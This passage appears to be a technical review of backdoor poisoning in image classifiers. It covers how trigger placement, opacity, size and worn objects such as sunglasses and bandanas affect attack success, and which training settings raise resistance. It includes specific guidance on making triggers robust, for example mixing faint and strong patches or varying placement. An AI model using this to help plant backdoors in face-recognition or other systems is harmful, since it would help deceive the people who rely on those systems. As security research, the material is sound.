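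CutMix can cover the patch, so the network has to recognize the class by its contents, or paste the patch into an image labeled mostly as another class. The 100% figure probably comes from a setting where every training image of the target class had the patch, because CutMix also raised clean accuracy by making the network learn what the class looks like. The reduction might be different if an attacker stamps only some of the class's images.

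### Varying the patch's place in training

Li and colleagues removed this sensitivity by training models on poisoned images in which the trigger's position and size varied. The solid patch then had an ASR of 100% on both networks, whether the test images were unchanged, flipped or shrunk by two or four pixels.

The black padding could have distorted this test if the models had learned to associate black edges with the target class. Li and colleagues therefore applied the same random changes to the clean training images, so that black edges appeared with every label. The models still reached 100%, so they had learned to recognize the patch itself in different places.

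The tolerance did not extend far beyond what the models had trained on. When Li and colleagues shrank test images by more than the largest amount used in training, the ASR fell sharply. So the same training might not make a backdoor work after a large rotation or with the patch in the middle of the picture.

Varied placement also seemed to require more poisoned images. The solid-patch attack used 12,500, and its ASR on unchanged test images did not fall. With the 1,250 used in the clean-label attack, ASR on those images fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19 and from 98.7% to 96.4% on ResNet-34, and it fell more when there was more variation in training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of poisoned images, but the clean-label attack also used correct labels and a fainter trigger, and they did not try it with more images.

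Carlini and Terzis's comparison of fixed and random positions is better evidence because they varied the number of stamped images while keeping the attack the same. With 75 stamped images, random positions did worse than a fixed corner, but above about 300 they did better. Both studies suggest that a network needs more examples to learn a patch in many places than in one, and that this disadvantage stops mattering once there are enough examples.

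### Face recognition and shifts toward the center

Shifting a trigger doesn't always make it less effective. *Trembling triggers*, a 2020 paper on face recognition, examines a backdoored model published by other researchers. The model distinguishes 2,622 people, and its trigger is a square pattern designed to produce a strong response in that network. The experiments changed the trigger before blending it into each photograph at 0.7 opacity, so the face stayed where it was.

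With the trigger in its usual place, the ASR was 89% on one photograph of each person. Moving the trigger toward the center of the image raised the ASR, but other displacements generally lowered it. The paper concludes that misplacing the trigger or covering part of it limits the attack the most. The small-image results by Li and colleagues therefore do not give a general rule for how quickly a backdoor weakens as the trigger moves from its usual place.

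The paper links the difference to how the trigger overlaps with the face. A square that covers more of the face hides features the network needs to identify the person, which leaves less evidence to counteract the trigger. The trigger's design may also matter because, unlike a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10, it uses responses the network had before the attack.

The ASR also had small peaks when the shift was a multiple of eight pixels. The test images were saved as JPEG files, which are compressed in blocks of 8×8 pixels. A trigger that moves by a whole number of blocks stays aligned with the block edges, so compression probably distorts it in a similar way. Even a simple shift can therefore change a patch's appearance after the image is saved.

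### Photographs of printed patches

A photograph changes a patch's position, size, angle and color at once. Li and colleagues printed some stamped CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed a few stamped pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10. The model trained with varied placement labeled all the photographs "deer", the target class, while the model trained with a fixed patch labeled them correctly.

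This fits the flip and padding results, but it is weak evidence. Neither the 2020 paper nor the workshop paper by Li and colleagues gives the number of photographs or an ASR. They also don't report how the models classified photographs of the same prints without the patch. Without that comparison, the results don't rule out that the model trained with varied placement labels many unfamiliar photographs "deer", with or without the patch.

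The yellow Post-it note that Gu and colleagues photographed in 2017 fits the same pattern, since their detector had trained on a trigger that moved with the signs. *Trembling triggers* includes a larger physical test, in which eight people showed real versions of the trigger to a camera. The paper reports that the network responded similarly to these and to digital triggers that had gone through the same changes.

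### Objects worn on the face

The most detailed experiment with real objects is the 2020 study by Wenger and colleagues. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. In 535 photographs the volunteer wore no trigger, and in the other 2,670 the volunteer wore one of seven objects: colored dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings.

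Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of three face-recognition networks that had been pretrained on large collections of faces. They randomly flipped the training photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width and height. The trigger moved with the face during training, unlike the patch in Li and colleagues' main experiments.

Wenger and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0 to 40% of the training set. The set contained only about 428 clean photographs, so a 15% rate means adding about 76 photographs with a trigger, and a 25% rate about 143. On VGG16, the ASR for six of the seven objects rose quickly and leveled off at 98% or more, and they conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15 to 25% of the data. That is similar to the number of poisoned images that digital patches needed on CIFAR-10, but it is a large share of the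 target class, since the target person had only about 43 clean training photographs.

The table shows the ASR at a 25% poison rate, averaged over the ten possible target people, with clean accuracy in brackets. The clean models had an accuracy of 99 to 100% and an ASR of 10%.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
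| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

On VGG16, every object except the earrings reached an ASR above 90% with a negligible effect on clean accuracy, which is how Wenger and colleagues summarize their results overall. But on DenseNet, the white tape reached only 81%, and on the other two networks, several objects that worked well as triggers reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

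#### Why the earrings failed

The earrings did poorly on VGG16 even with more poison. At a 40% poison rate, or about 285 photographs, their attack success rate reached 80%, while clean accuracy fell to 75%. Wenger and colleagues rule out size as the cause, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. That leaves the earrings' appearance and their location at the edge of the face as possible causes.

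To separate the two, they digitally moved the earring to different distances and angles from the center of the face and trained three new models for each location. The ASR fell as the earring moved away from the center. They then did the reverse, moving the bandana and the sunglasses to the neck. The trigger was in the same area in training and at test time, so this experiment tests where a backdoor is easy to plant, not what happens when a trigger moves after training.

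| Object | Network | ASR on the face | Clean accuracy | ASR off the face | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 69% | 91% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 93% | 86% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 100% | 72% | 93% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 100% | 88% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
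| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 98% | 100% | 82% |

For VGG16 and ResNet50, all three objects had a higher ASR on the face than off it, so location mattered more than the object's appearance. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are not on the face. The DenseNet results fit that conclusion less well. The bandana's ASR fell by only three points off the face, and the sunglasses' ASR rose by five. Clean accuracy, however, dropped by 30 points with the bandana and 16 with the sunglasses.

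Part of the off-face ASR may come from this damage rather than from the trigger. Wenger and colleagues found that the poisoned models tended to misclassify clean photographs as the target person. If DenseNet with the earrings had a clean accuracy of 63% and all its errors went to the target, it would assign 47% of clean photographs to that person (37% by mistake and 10% correctly). The ASR of 86% is well above this, so the earrings did have an effect, but a smaller one than we would infer by comparing 86% with a clean model's 10% floor.

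They attribute the lost accuracy to the network failing to use the trigger and learning from the faces in the poisoned photographs instead. These photographs show other people under the target person's name, so the network starts to associate facial features with the wrong person. Heat maps support the first part of this explanation by showing that the network with the earring backdoor still relied mainly on the face, even when the person wore the earrings.

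The face may matter so much because of the networks' earlier training. They had learned to tell people apart, a task for which the neck and background are of little use, and Wenger and colleagues left most of their layers unchanged. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned photographs might learn an off-face trigger more easily, but Wenger and colleagues did not test this.

#### Other people, real objects and lookalikes

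Most objects still worked as triggers when the attacker controlled less of the data. Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures to the dataset, so the poisoned photographs came from only 10 of 75 people, and chose the target from among the public figures. On VGG16, the sunglasses, the bandana and the two tattoos had an ASR of 97 to 100%, but the ASR fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape.

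A backdoor could also carry over from a digital object to a real one. Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in, then tested them on people wearing real ones. The ASR was about the same as with pasted objects. In another test, they filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting and automatically cropped the faces from the video. The ASR was 95%. Cropping to the face helps keep the object in roughly the same part of the image, so face recognition is an easier case for a physical trigger than a street scene, where a sign can appear anywhere.

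The tolerance that lets a model recognize a bandana in different photographs can also make it react to similar objects. Wenger and colleagues tested 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands and scarves. More than half of them set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. The same accessories set it off 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses set it off at all.

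Much of that specificity came from the clean photographs, in which three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses. The model therefore had to learn that glasses alone did not indicate the target person. When Wenger and colleagues removed these three volunteers from the training data, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time.

They also ran a small test on objects instead of faces, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger and nine classes such as mugs and backpacks. Both the ASR and clean accuracy were around 90% once the poison rate passed 5 to 10%. But the clean images came from ImageNet, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The network could have learned to tell the two sets of photographs apart without relying on the sticker, and the researchers report no test on sticker-free photographs of their own.

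## What happens when the patch is smaller, fainter or recolored at test time

A test patch can differ from the training patch in color, brightness or size, as well as position. A user may adjust a picture's colors, poor light may darken a sticker, and a sticker looks half as wide from twice the distance. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested changes of brightness and color on the same kind of CIFAR-10 models whose backdoors failed when the patch was shifted or flipped.

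### Brightness, color and noise

In the first test, the training patch was a solid 3×3 square of black pixels (value 0) and gray pixels (value 128). At test time, Li and colleagues kept the patch in its corner and changed the gray pixels to other values between 0 and 255. Darker values sharply lowered the ASR, but brighter ones had no effect on it.

A brighter patch isn't always a stronger trigger. On a medium gray background, pixels with a value of 128 barely change the image, so darkening them makes the patch differ more from the background. But it also reduces the contrast inside the patch, which becomes a plain black square when those pixels reach 0. The network may have relied more on the pattern of light and dark pixels than on how much the patch stood out from its surroundings.

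Li and colleagues then changed whole test images, using ResNet-34 and a black-and-white patch. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation left the ASR at 100%, as did random noise, even when strong enough to cut clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 20 on the 0–255 scale, while the patch's black and white pixels differ by 255, so the pattern remained clear.

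The patch must still have been working, because errors from the low clean accuracy can't explain all the stamped images that ended up in the target class. Even if every error on the noisy images had gone to the target class, that would account for at most 71% of the non-target images.

The color tests are weaker evidence than they look, because two of the four changed only hue or saturation, which black and white pixels don't have, and so left the patch unaltered. The brightness test was mild. At the largest setting, the software multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, which lowers white to 153 at most and leaves black unchanged. In this test, the ASR fell slightly more for fainter triggers, from 100% to 98.4% for a patch with an opacity of 0.2 and from 98.7% to 92.6% for the four-corner clean-label trigger. None of these tests shows what happens when, for example, a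 red patch turns green.

### A grid of training and test patches

Li and colleagues changed only the test patch, but Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also varied the training patch in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a separate model for each opacity or size and tested each model at all the other opacities or sizes. Chen and colleagues had already varied training and test opacity separately in 2017, and a Delft thesis by Shokri Kalisa (2023) had questioned the need for equal trigger intensity in federated learning, where many contributors train a shared model without sharing their data. Lin, Zhao and colleagues present their study as the first systematic one of such mismatches.

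In the grid of results, each row is one trained model and each column is one version of the test patch. Most backdoor papers report the diagonal cells, where the test patch matches the training patch. The test patch is stronger than the training patch to the right of the diagonal and weaker to the left.

The table shows part of the finest grid, with ASR in percent, for a white 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits. A model without a backdoor scores 9.8% because Lin and colleagues include images of the target class.

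| Training opacity | Test 0.1 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 | Test 0.5 | Test 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 24.7 | 35.5 |
| 0.2 | 63.6 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 43.5 | 91.9 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| 1.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 76.8 | 99.9 |

The model trained with patches at an opacity of 0.2 responded to almost every solid patch, but the model trained on solid patches did not respond to patches at 0.2. In a black corner, a white patch at half opacity is a gray patch with a value of about 128, so this grid also tests brightness. The results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that darkening the patch weakens the attack and brightening it does not.

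If the training patch is too faint, the network barely learns the backdoor. With a training opacity of 0.1, even a solid test patch brought the ASR to only 35.5%. For a given test patch, the ASR therefore rises and then falls as the training patch gets stronger. At a test opacity of 0.5, the ASR peaked at 99.5% for the model trained at an opacity of 0.35, slightly fainter than the test patch.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In a second, coarser MNIST grid in the same paper, the model trained on solid patches had an ASR of 22.0% at a test opacity of 0.5, compared with 76.8% in the first grid. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

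### Opacity on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, poisoned. These are the ASRs in percent for a square patch.

| Training opacity | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 | Test 0.5 | Test 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| 0.3 | 89.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 92.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.7 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
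| 1.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 46.5 | 100.0 |

For models trained at opacities of 0.5 and above, the ASR dropped to about 50% when the test opacity was roughly half the training opacity. A backdoor trained on a solid patch stopped working reliably at a test opacity of about 0.5, and one trained at 0.5 did so at about 0.2.

With 2,500 poisoned images, the model trained at 0.2 opacity hardly learned the backdoor, and its ASR was 13.3% when the test patch had the same opacity. With 5,000 poisoned images, that ASR was 70.7%, and a solid test patch raised it to 97.2%.

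Chance also affects the results near the point where a backdoor starts to fail. Lin and colleagues report two grids for ResNet-18 with a 10% poison rate, apparently with the same settings. At a test opacity of 0.5, the model trained on solid patches had an ASR of 51.3% in one grid and 75.8% in the other. They don't report the spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size between neighboring cells are weak evidence of a real effect.

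The asymmetry also appeared in seven other networks, with two exceptions. SimpleViT, which divides an image into tiles and compares them with one another, tolerated weak test patches much better. After training on solid patches, it still had an ASR of 70.2% at a test opacity of 0.2, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its larger size. Making a test patch stronger usually doesn't harm a backdoor, but it did in EfficientNet B0, a convolutional network. After training at an opacity of 0.2, its ASR was 100% at a test opacity of 0.4 but only 62.0% with a solid patch.

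Training with faint patches lowers clean accuracy slightly more than training with solid ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that strong triggers are easier to learn and so interfere less with the ordinary task. The drop was below two percentage points in all their tests.

### Patch size on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues tested patch size with pictures of a bomb, a flower and a Pokémon character, scaled to between 2 and 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR in percent for the Pokémon patch, again with 2,500 poisoned images.

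| Training width | Test 3 pixels | Test 5 pixels | Test 7 pixels | Test 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 96.1 | 97.9 | 90.1 | 48.1 |
| 5 pixels | 36.1 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 10 pixels | 12.0 | 27.9 | 92.3 | 99.9 |

Shrinking the patch reduced the attack success rate (ASR) about as much as fading it did. Going from 10 pixels to 5 halves the trigger strength, just as going from an opacity of 1.0 to 0.5 does, and the ASR fell to 27.9%. But enlarging the patch was less reliable than making it more opaque. Almost every 5-pixel patch triggered the backdoor in the model trained on 3-pixel patches, but only half of the 10-pixel patches did.

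This tolerance of larger patches also varied between training runs. Lin and colleagues trained two more models on 3-pixel patches, each with 5,000 poisoned images. One classified 91.7% of images with a 10-pixel patch as the target class, and the other only 17.8%. Both had an ASR above 97% with the patch they had trained on, so a test using only that patch would not have revealed the difference.

ASR also depended on the picture used as the patch. At a width of 3 pixels in both training and testing, the flower reached an ASR of 54.6% and the bomb 13.4%, compared with 96.1% for the Pokémon. A larger test patch raised the flower's ASR to about 80%, but the bomb's never exceeded 29% because the network had hardly learned it.

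Enlarging the patch at test time failed most clearly on CelebA, a set of face photographs that Lin and colleagues used at 128×128 pixels. A flower patch that was 8 pixels wide in training had an ASR of 99.5% at 10 pixels but only 37.2% at 12, not far above the roughly 28% that a failed backdoor scored in that experiment. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of overlap between the small patch and the large one. In a follow-up test, backdoors trained with small white rings also failed with much larger ones, whose rims cover different pixels. A fan-shaped flower, which overlaps more with its original shape as it grows, did better.

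### Why the effect is asymmetric

A simplified network makes the asymmetry easier to see. Suppose it multiplies the change at each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and assigns the image to the target class if the total exceeds a threshold c. With weights w, the patch contributes

$$\alpha\, w\cdot(t-x)$$

which is proportional to the opacity α. To respond to a solid patch, the network only needs w·(t − x) to be greater than c. If it is just above c, the same patch at half opacity fails. To respond at an opacity of 0.3, the network needs w·(t − x) to be more than 3.3 times c, and a solid patch then exceeds the threshold with plenty to spare.

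Training only on solid patches doesn't push the network to react to faint ones. Once the network classifies the stamped images confidently, their loss is small, so further training does little to make it more sensitive. Training on clean images also limits sensitivity, because some of them contain patterns that look a little like the patch.

Lin and colleagues' measurements inside the network fit this account. They compared the activity of the neurons most involved in the backdoor on stamped and clean images. The two sets of values moved further apart as the test patch became more opaque, and overlapped more when the training patch was stronger. Real networks are not linear, though, and the simplified version can't explain why a solid patch worked less well on EfficientNet than a faint one.

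### Mixing strong and weak patches in training

Training on two patch opacities at once made the backdoor respond to a wider range of test patches. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, giving half of the poisoned images a patch at 0.1 opacity and the other half a more opaque one. They then recorded each model's lowest attack success rate across test opacities from 0.1 to 1.0.

In Lin and colleagues' detailed results, mixing opacities of 0.7 and 0.1 gave 92.77% for this worst-case ASR, while mixing 1.0 and 0.1 gave 66.98%. Their abstract mistakenly attributes the 92.77% to the mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, reporting it as a rise from 10.61%. The 66.98% is still a large improvement, but a solid patch was the least effective of the opacities from 0.4 upward that were mixed with 0.1. The ranking of the others is irregular and may be due to chance.

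Almost all of the gain from mixing opacities in training came at a test opacity of 0.1, where the backdoor failed in every model trained on a single opacity. At test opacities of 0.2 or higher, mixing was hardly necessary, because a model trained only at 0.3 had an ASR of at least 92.6%.

Training on a mixture of strong and faint patches made the backdoor work much better on faint test patches than training on faint patches alone. When all 5,000 poisoned images had a patch at an opacity of 0.1, the ASR on equally faint test patches was 11.6%. When half of those images had a patch at 0.7 instead, the ASR on the same test patches was 92.8%. The stronger patches probably helped the network learn the pattern, and the faint ones then made it more sensitive to that pattern.

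Mixing patch sizes in training also worked. With patches 3 and 10 pixels wide, the ASR was 80.9% on 2-pixel patches and at least 97.8% on every width from 3 to 10, including widths not used in training. When the training patches were 3 and 4 pixels wide instead, the ASR on 10-pixel patches was only 21.0%.

### What a reported success rate covers

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the patch used in training and the patch used at test time. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, trained on solid patches, had an ASR of 100% at a test opacity of 1.0, 46.5% at 0.5 and 10.3% at 0.3. A paper that reported only the first figure would be giving the most favorable case for the attack on that model.

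Chen and colleagues trained on see-through glasses but tested with solid ones, which usually gives a higher ASR than testing with equally faint glasses. Li and colleagues used an opacity of 0.2 for both training and testing. "Opacity 0.2" therefore describes an easier test in Chen's experiments than in Li's, so the poison counts the two groups needed are not directly comparable.

In their 2023 grid, Abad and colleagues used the same patch size and color in training and testing. They found that training with an 8% patch often plants a backdoor when training with a 6% patch fails to. These tests don't show whether a model trained on the 8% patch would respond to a smaller one, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it may not.

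A patch on a real object looks smaller from farther away. Lin and colleagues took models trained on digital patches and tested them on photographs of real stickers at different sizes and distances. The attack could succeed when the sticker appeared larger than the training patch and failed when it appeared smaller. They report a lower success rate than in the digital tests but don't give a figure. The attack in *BadNets* had an advantage because Gu and colleagues scaled the stickers to signs of many sizes during training.

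### Place and strength

In Li and colleagues' experiment, shifting the patch by two or three pixels halved the ASR. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, making the patch more than three times as opaque as in training left the ASR at 100%. These results don't conflict, because raising the opacity multiplies the change at every pixel by the same factor, whereas moving the patch keeps the trigger strength roughly the same but changes other pixels.

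In the simplified network above, different weights process the patch when it moves, and training on a static trigger never required those weights to respond to it. Making the patch stronger can't compensate if those weights are close to zero. Li and colleagues shifted a patch that was already solid, and it still failed. In a real convolutional network, the weights for different positions are less strictly separated, but the flip results suggest that the separation can be nearly complete.

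Changing a patch's size changes both its strength and the position of its details. If one corner of the flower patch on CelebA stayed fixed as the patch grew from 8 to 12 pixels, the far edge moved by four pixels and the details in between moved less. A larger patch is stronger, but its details no longer lie where the network learned them, which would explain why enlarging a patch sometimes made the backdoor fail when raising its opacity did not.

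None of these studies varied opacity and position together. A useful test would be to train a model on a faint patch and then shift a solid one at test time. If the extra sensitivity from faint training patches applies only at the original position, the solid patch should still fail once it is shifted by two or three pixels. If it applies across the image, the backdoor should tolerate larger shifts.

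## How the network and the training settings change the result

The same patch at the same poison rate can produce a strong backdoor in one network and a weak one in another. AlexNet's resistance in the 2023 grid was an extreme case, though its frozen layers may have been partly responsible. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared three other networks on the same poisoned data.

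### Three networks under the same attack

Truong and colleagues used ResNet-50, NasNet and NasNet-Mobile, a smaller version of NasNet, all pretrained on ImageNet. They trained them further, at 224×224 pixels, on CIFAR-10 or on Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. In their dirty-label attack, stamped images replaced 10% of the target class, which is about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (roughly 300 images) and 1.7 to 2.5% of the Flowers training set.

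The patch was a solid black square 22 pixels wide, or 9.8% of the width of a Flowers image. It sat either at a fixed place near the top left or at a random place in each image. Two fainter triggers covered the whole image. One was a set of vertical stripes at an opacity of 0.1, and the other was a noise-like pattern at 0.5. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, too small for a 22-pixel square placed 22 pixels from the edge, so the researchers must have enlarged the images or shrunk the square.

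The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over all possible target classes. Stamped images of the target class don't count.

| Dataset | Network | Square, fixed place | Square, random place | Stripes | Noise-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75 | 64 | 24 | 26 |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65 | 58 | 18 | 6 |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74 | 61 | 90 | 55 |
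| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74 | 53 | 63 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67 | 43 | 79 | 16 |

On Flowers, the fixed square's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 33% to 75% depending on the network. On CIFAR-10 it ranged only from 67% to 74%, so NasNet-Mobile's resistance did not carry over to that dataset. The best trigger also changed with the dataset. The stripes did worse than the fixed square on every network with Flowers, but better on two of the three with CIFAR-10.

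Truong and colleagues stopped each run when validation accuracy no longer improved. NasNet-Mobile trained longest, for 26.5 epochs on average, compared with 14.6 for ResNet-50, so shorter training doesn't explain its low figures. Its small size may have contributed, since Carlini and Terzis could not plant a backdoor in their smallest network. But NasNet, the largest of the three networks, never had the highest ASR outright. Each figure also averages only five or ten runs, one per target class, so a gap of ten points could be due to chance.

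All the square's results are low compared with the 99.9% that Yang and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch and about a sixth as many stamped images. Truong and colleagues used a different patch and different networks, but their training may also have lowered the results. Their ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of only about 74% on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet in the 2023 grid reached almost 97%.

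The ASR also depended on which classes the patched training images came from. With the fixed square on Flowers, NasNet's ASR was 71% when the patched images came from all the other classes and 37% when the same number came from a single class. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the patch better when it appears on many kinds of image. If they tested on all the other classes in both cases, part of the gap comes from classes that never had the patch in training. Yang and colleagues found such a gap with their single-class attack.

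### Regularizers and a few more epochs

Regularizers are additions to training that discourage a network from relying on peculiarities of its training images. Truong and colleagues tested four of them on ResNet-50, using the Flowers dataset and the fixed square patch, and trained 50 models for each. Without a regularizer, the average ASR was 82%. The earlier comparison gave 75% for the same network, patch and dataset. Training details and chance can produce a difference of this size.

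The soft-nearest-neighbors loss lowered the average ASR the most, to 51%. It depends on how likely an image's nearest neighbors in the network's last internal layer are to share its class. Its results varied more from run to run than those of the other methods, so it did not protect every model. Logit squeezing, which penalizes large output scores, lowered the ASR less, as did a contrastive loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes other classes away. All three methods slightly reduced clean accuracy. Manifold mixup, which blends the internal representations of two images, reduced neither clean accuracy nor the ASR.

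Training for a few more epochs on clean images had a much larger effect. Truong and colleagues continued training each model on a held-out clean set a quarter as large as the poisoned one. The ASR of the fixed square, in percent, changed as follows.

| Network | Flowers, before | Flowers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 8 | 74 | 4 |
| NasNet | 65 | 18 | 74 | 9 |
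| NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 5 | 67 | 5 |

Little of ResNet-50's backdoor remained after the extra training, since ordinary errors alone would give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 3% on either dataset. NasNet kept the most of its backdoor, although its ASR had started no higher than ResNet-50's. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The extra training was less reliable against high-opacity whole-image triggers, some of which survived it.

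Truong and colleagues conclude that a user can't spot a poisoned model from its accuracy. Their evidence is that each model was about as accurate on validation images from the poisoned set as on clean ones. A comparison with models trained only on clean data would test this more directly, but the stable accuracy during the extra clean training also supports their conclusion.

### The smallest poison rate as a property of the training setup

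A fixed poison rate can hide differences between setups, because most backdoors work well once there are enough stamped images. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) instead measure the poison rate at which a backdoor starts to work. They call this rate the resistance point and treat it as a property of the whole training setup.

To find the resistance point, they train 27 models with poison rates that rise from 0.001% to 1% of the whole training set, each about 30% higher than the last, and measure every model's ASR on a fully stamped test set. As the rate rises, the ASR climbs faster and faster, then levels off. The resistance point is where the climb begins to slow. In practice, they use the rate at which the ASR is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. This is a looser standard than the 90% ASR that Yang and colleagues used in their search for minimum rates.

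The person running the training doesn't know what trigger an attacker might use, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose one that is especially easy to learn, a random pattern covering 5% of the input's values. Inputs with the pattern get false labels. They argue that any realistic backdoor needs more poison than this one, so their result is a lower bound on the amount needed. They regard larger triggers as pointless, because a patch that large can be designed to fool an unpoisoned model.

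The software treats the image as one long list of numbers and lays the trigger pattern over a continuous stretch of it, so the trigger isn't a square patch. On CIFAR-10, the pattern covers about 154 of 3,072 values, which could be almost five full rows of a single color channel.

The table shows the resistance point with ordinary training settings and with settings chosen to raise it. The numbers of images in brackets are calculated from the size of each training set.

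| Dataset | Resistance point, ordinary settings | Resistance point, chosen settings | Increase | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 3.4× | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 3.9× | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 5.3× | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 2.5× | 57.9% → 54.6% |

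Three images are far fewer than the 50 to 75 that solid patches needed on CIFAR-10 in other experiments, but the trigger here was larger and only had to work about half the time. Adding or removing one image changes the result by a third, so the exact figure means little. The Fashion-MNIST figure is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.27% for the ordinary settings, nearly eight times the value in its table.

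#### Smaller and moving triggers

The resistance point rises as the trigger gets smaller. On CIFAR-10, a single pixel in the top right corner needed 97 poisoned images, or 0.194% of the training set. That is 32 times as many as the 5% pattern needed, which covers about 50 times as many values. Yang and colleagues' one-pixel trigger needed more images, but it was faint and had to reach a higher attack success rate.

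A pattern that changed its size and position from image to image needed a poison rate of 0.256%, or 128 images. This is consistent with the finding that a network needs more examples to learn a patch in many positions. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the pattern also changed size.

### Which settings raise it, and what they cost

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked for more resistant setups by searching through hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. These included the number of images in a batch, the optimizer (the rule for calculating changes to the parameters), the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes them) and simple regularizers, such as giving some training images random labels.

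They trained 360 models with different settings on a training set poisoned at twice the ordinary resistance point. They chose settings that kept clean accuracy high and the attack success rate low, then measured the resistance point again. On the four image datasets, it rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

The chosen settings also helped against triggers that the search had not used. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel trigger needed 294 poisoned images instead of 97, and the moving pattern needed 388 instead of 128, about three times as many in both cases. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 and 3.1 points, respectively.

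Larger gains in resistance came with large losses in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point by a factor of 9.3 lowered clean accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it by a factor of 104 lowered clean accuracy by 42.4 points. The second model's clean accuracy was only 46.9%, which would make it useless for most purposes, and the 5% pattern still required poisoning only 0.62% of the training set.

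Settings that stop a network from learning a patch from a few images may also stop it from learning anything else that appears in only a few images, which would explain the loss of accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this by removing 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, which left 500. The settings that resisted the backdoor lowered accuracy on cats, so the average over all classes can understate the loss for a rare class.

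Changing the network as well as the training settings may increase resistance with less loss of clean accuracy. In a small test with a simple convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, searching over the training settings alone raised the resistance point by a factor of 3.4 and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. When the search also varied the network's design, including its filters and dropout, the resistance point rose by a factor of 6.9 and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The test was presented as an illustration, and one small network on one easy dataset is not much to generalize from.

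The CIFAR-10 models in these experiments trained for only ten epochs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that networks memorize unusual images, including stamped ones, more easily when they are larger or train for longer. A resistance point therefore needs to be measured again when the setup changes.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, instead measure a model's vulnerability by how fast it learns the backdoor. They track the loss on stamped images as the model gradually learns them, and take a steeper curve as a sign of greater vulnerability. They also measure how far the model's parameters move from their starting values during this learning, which indicates how much the backdoor changes the classifier.

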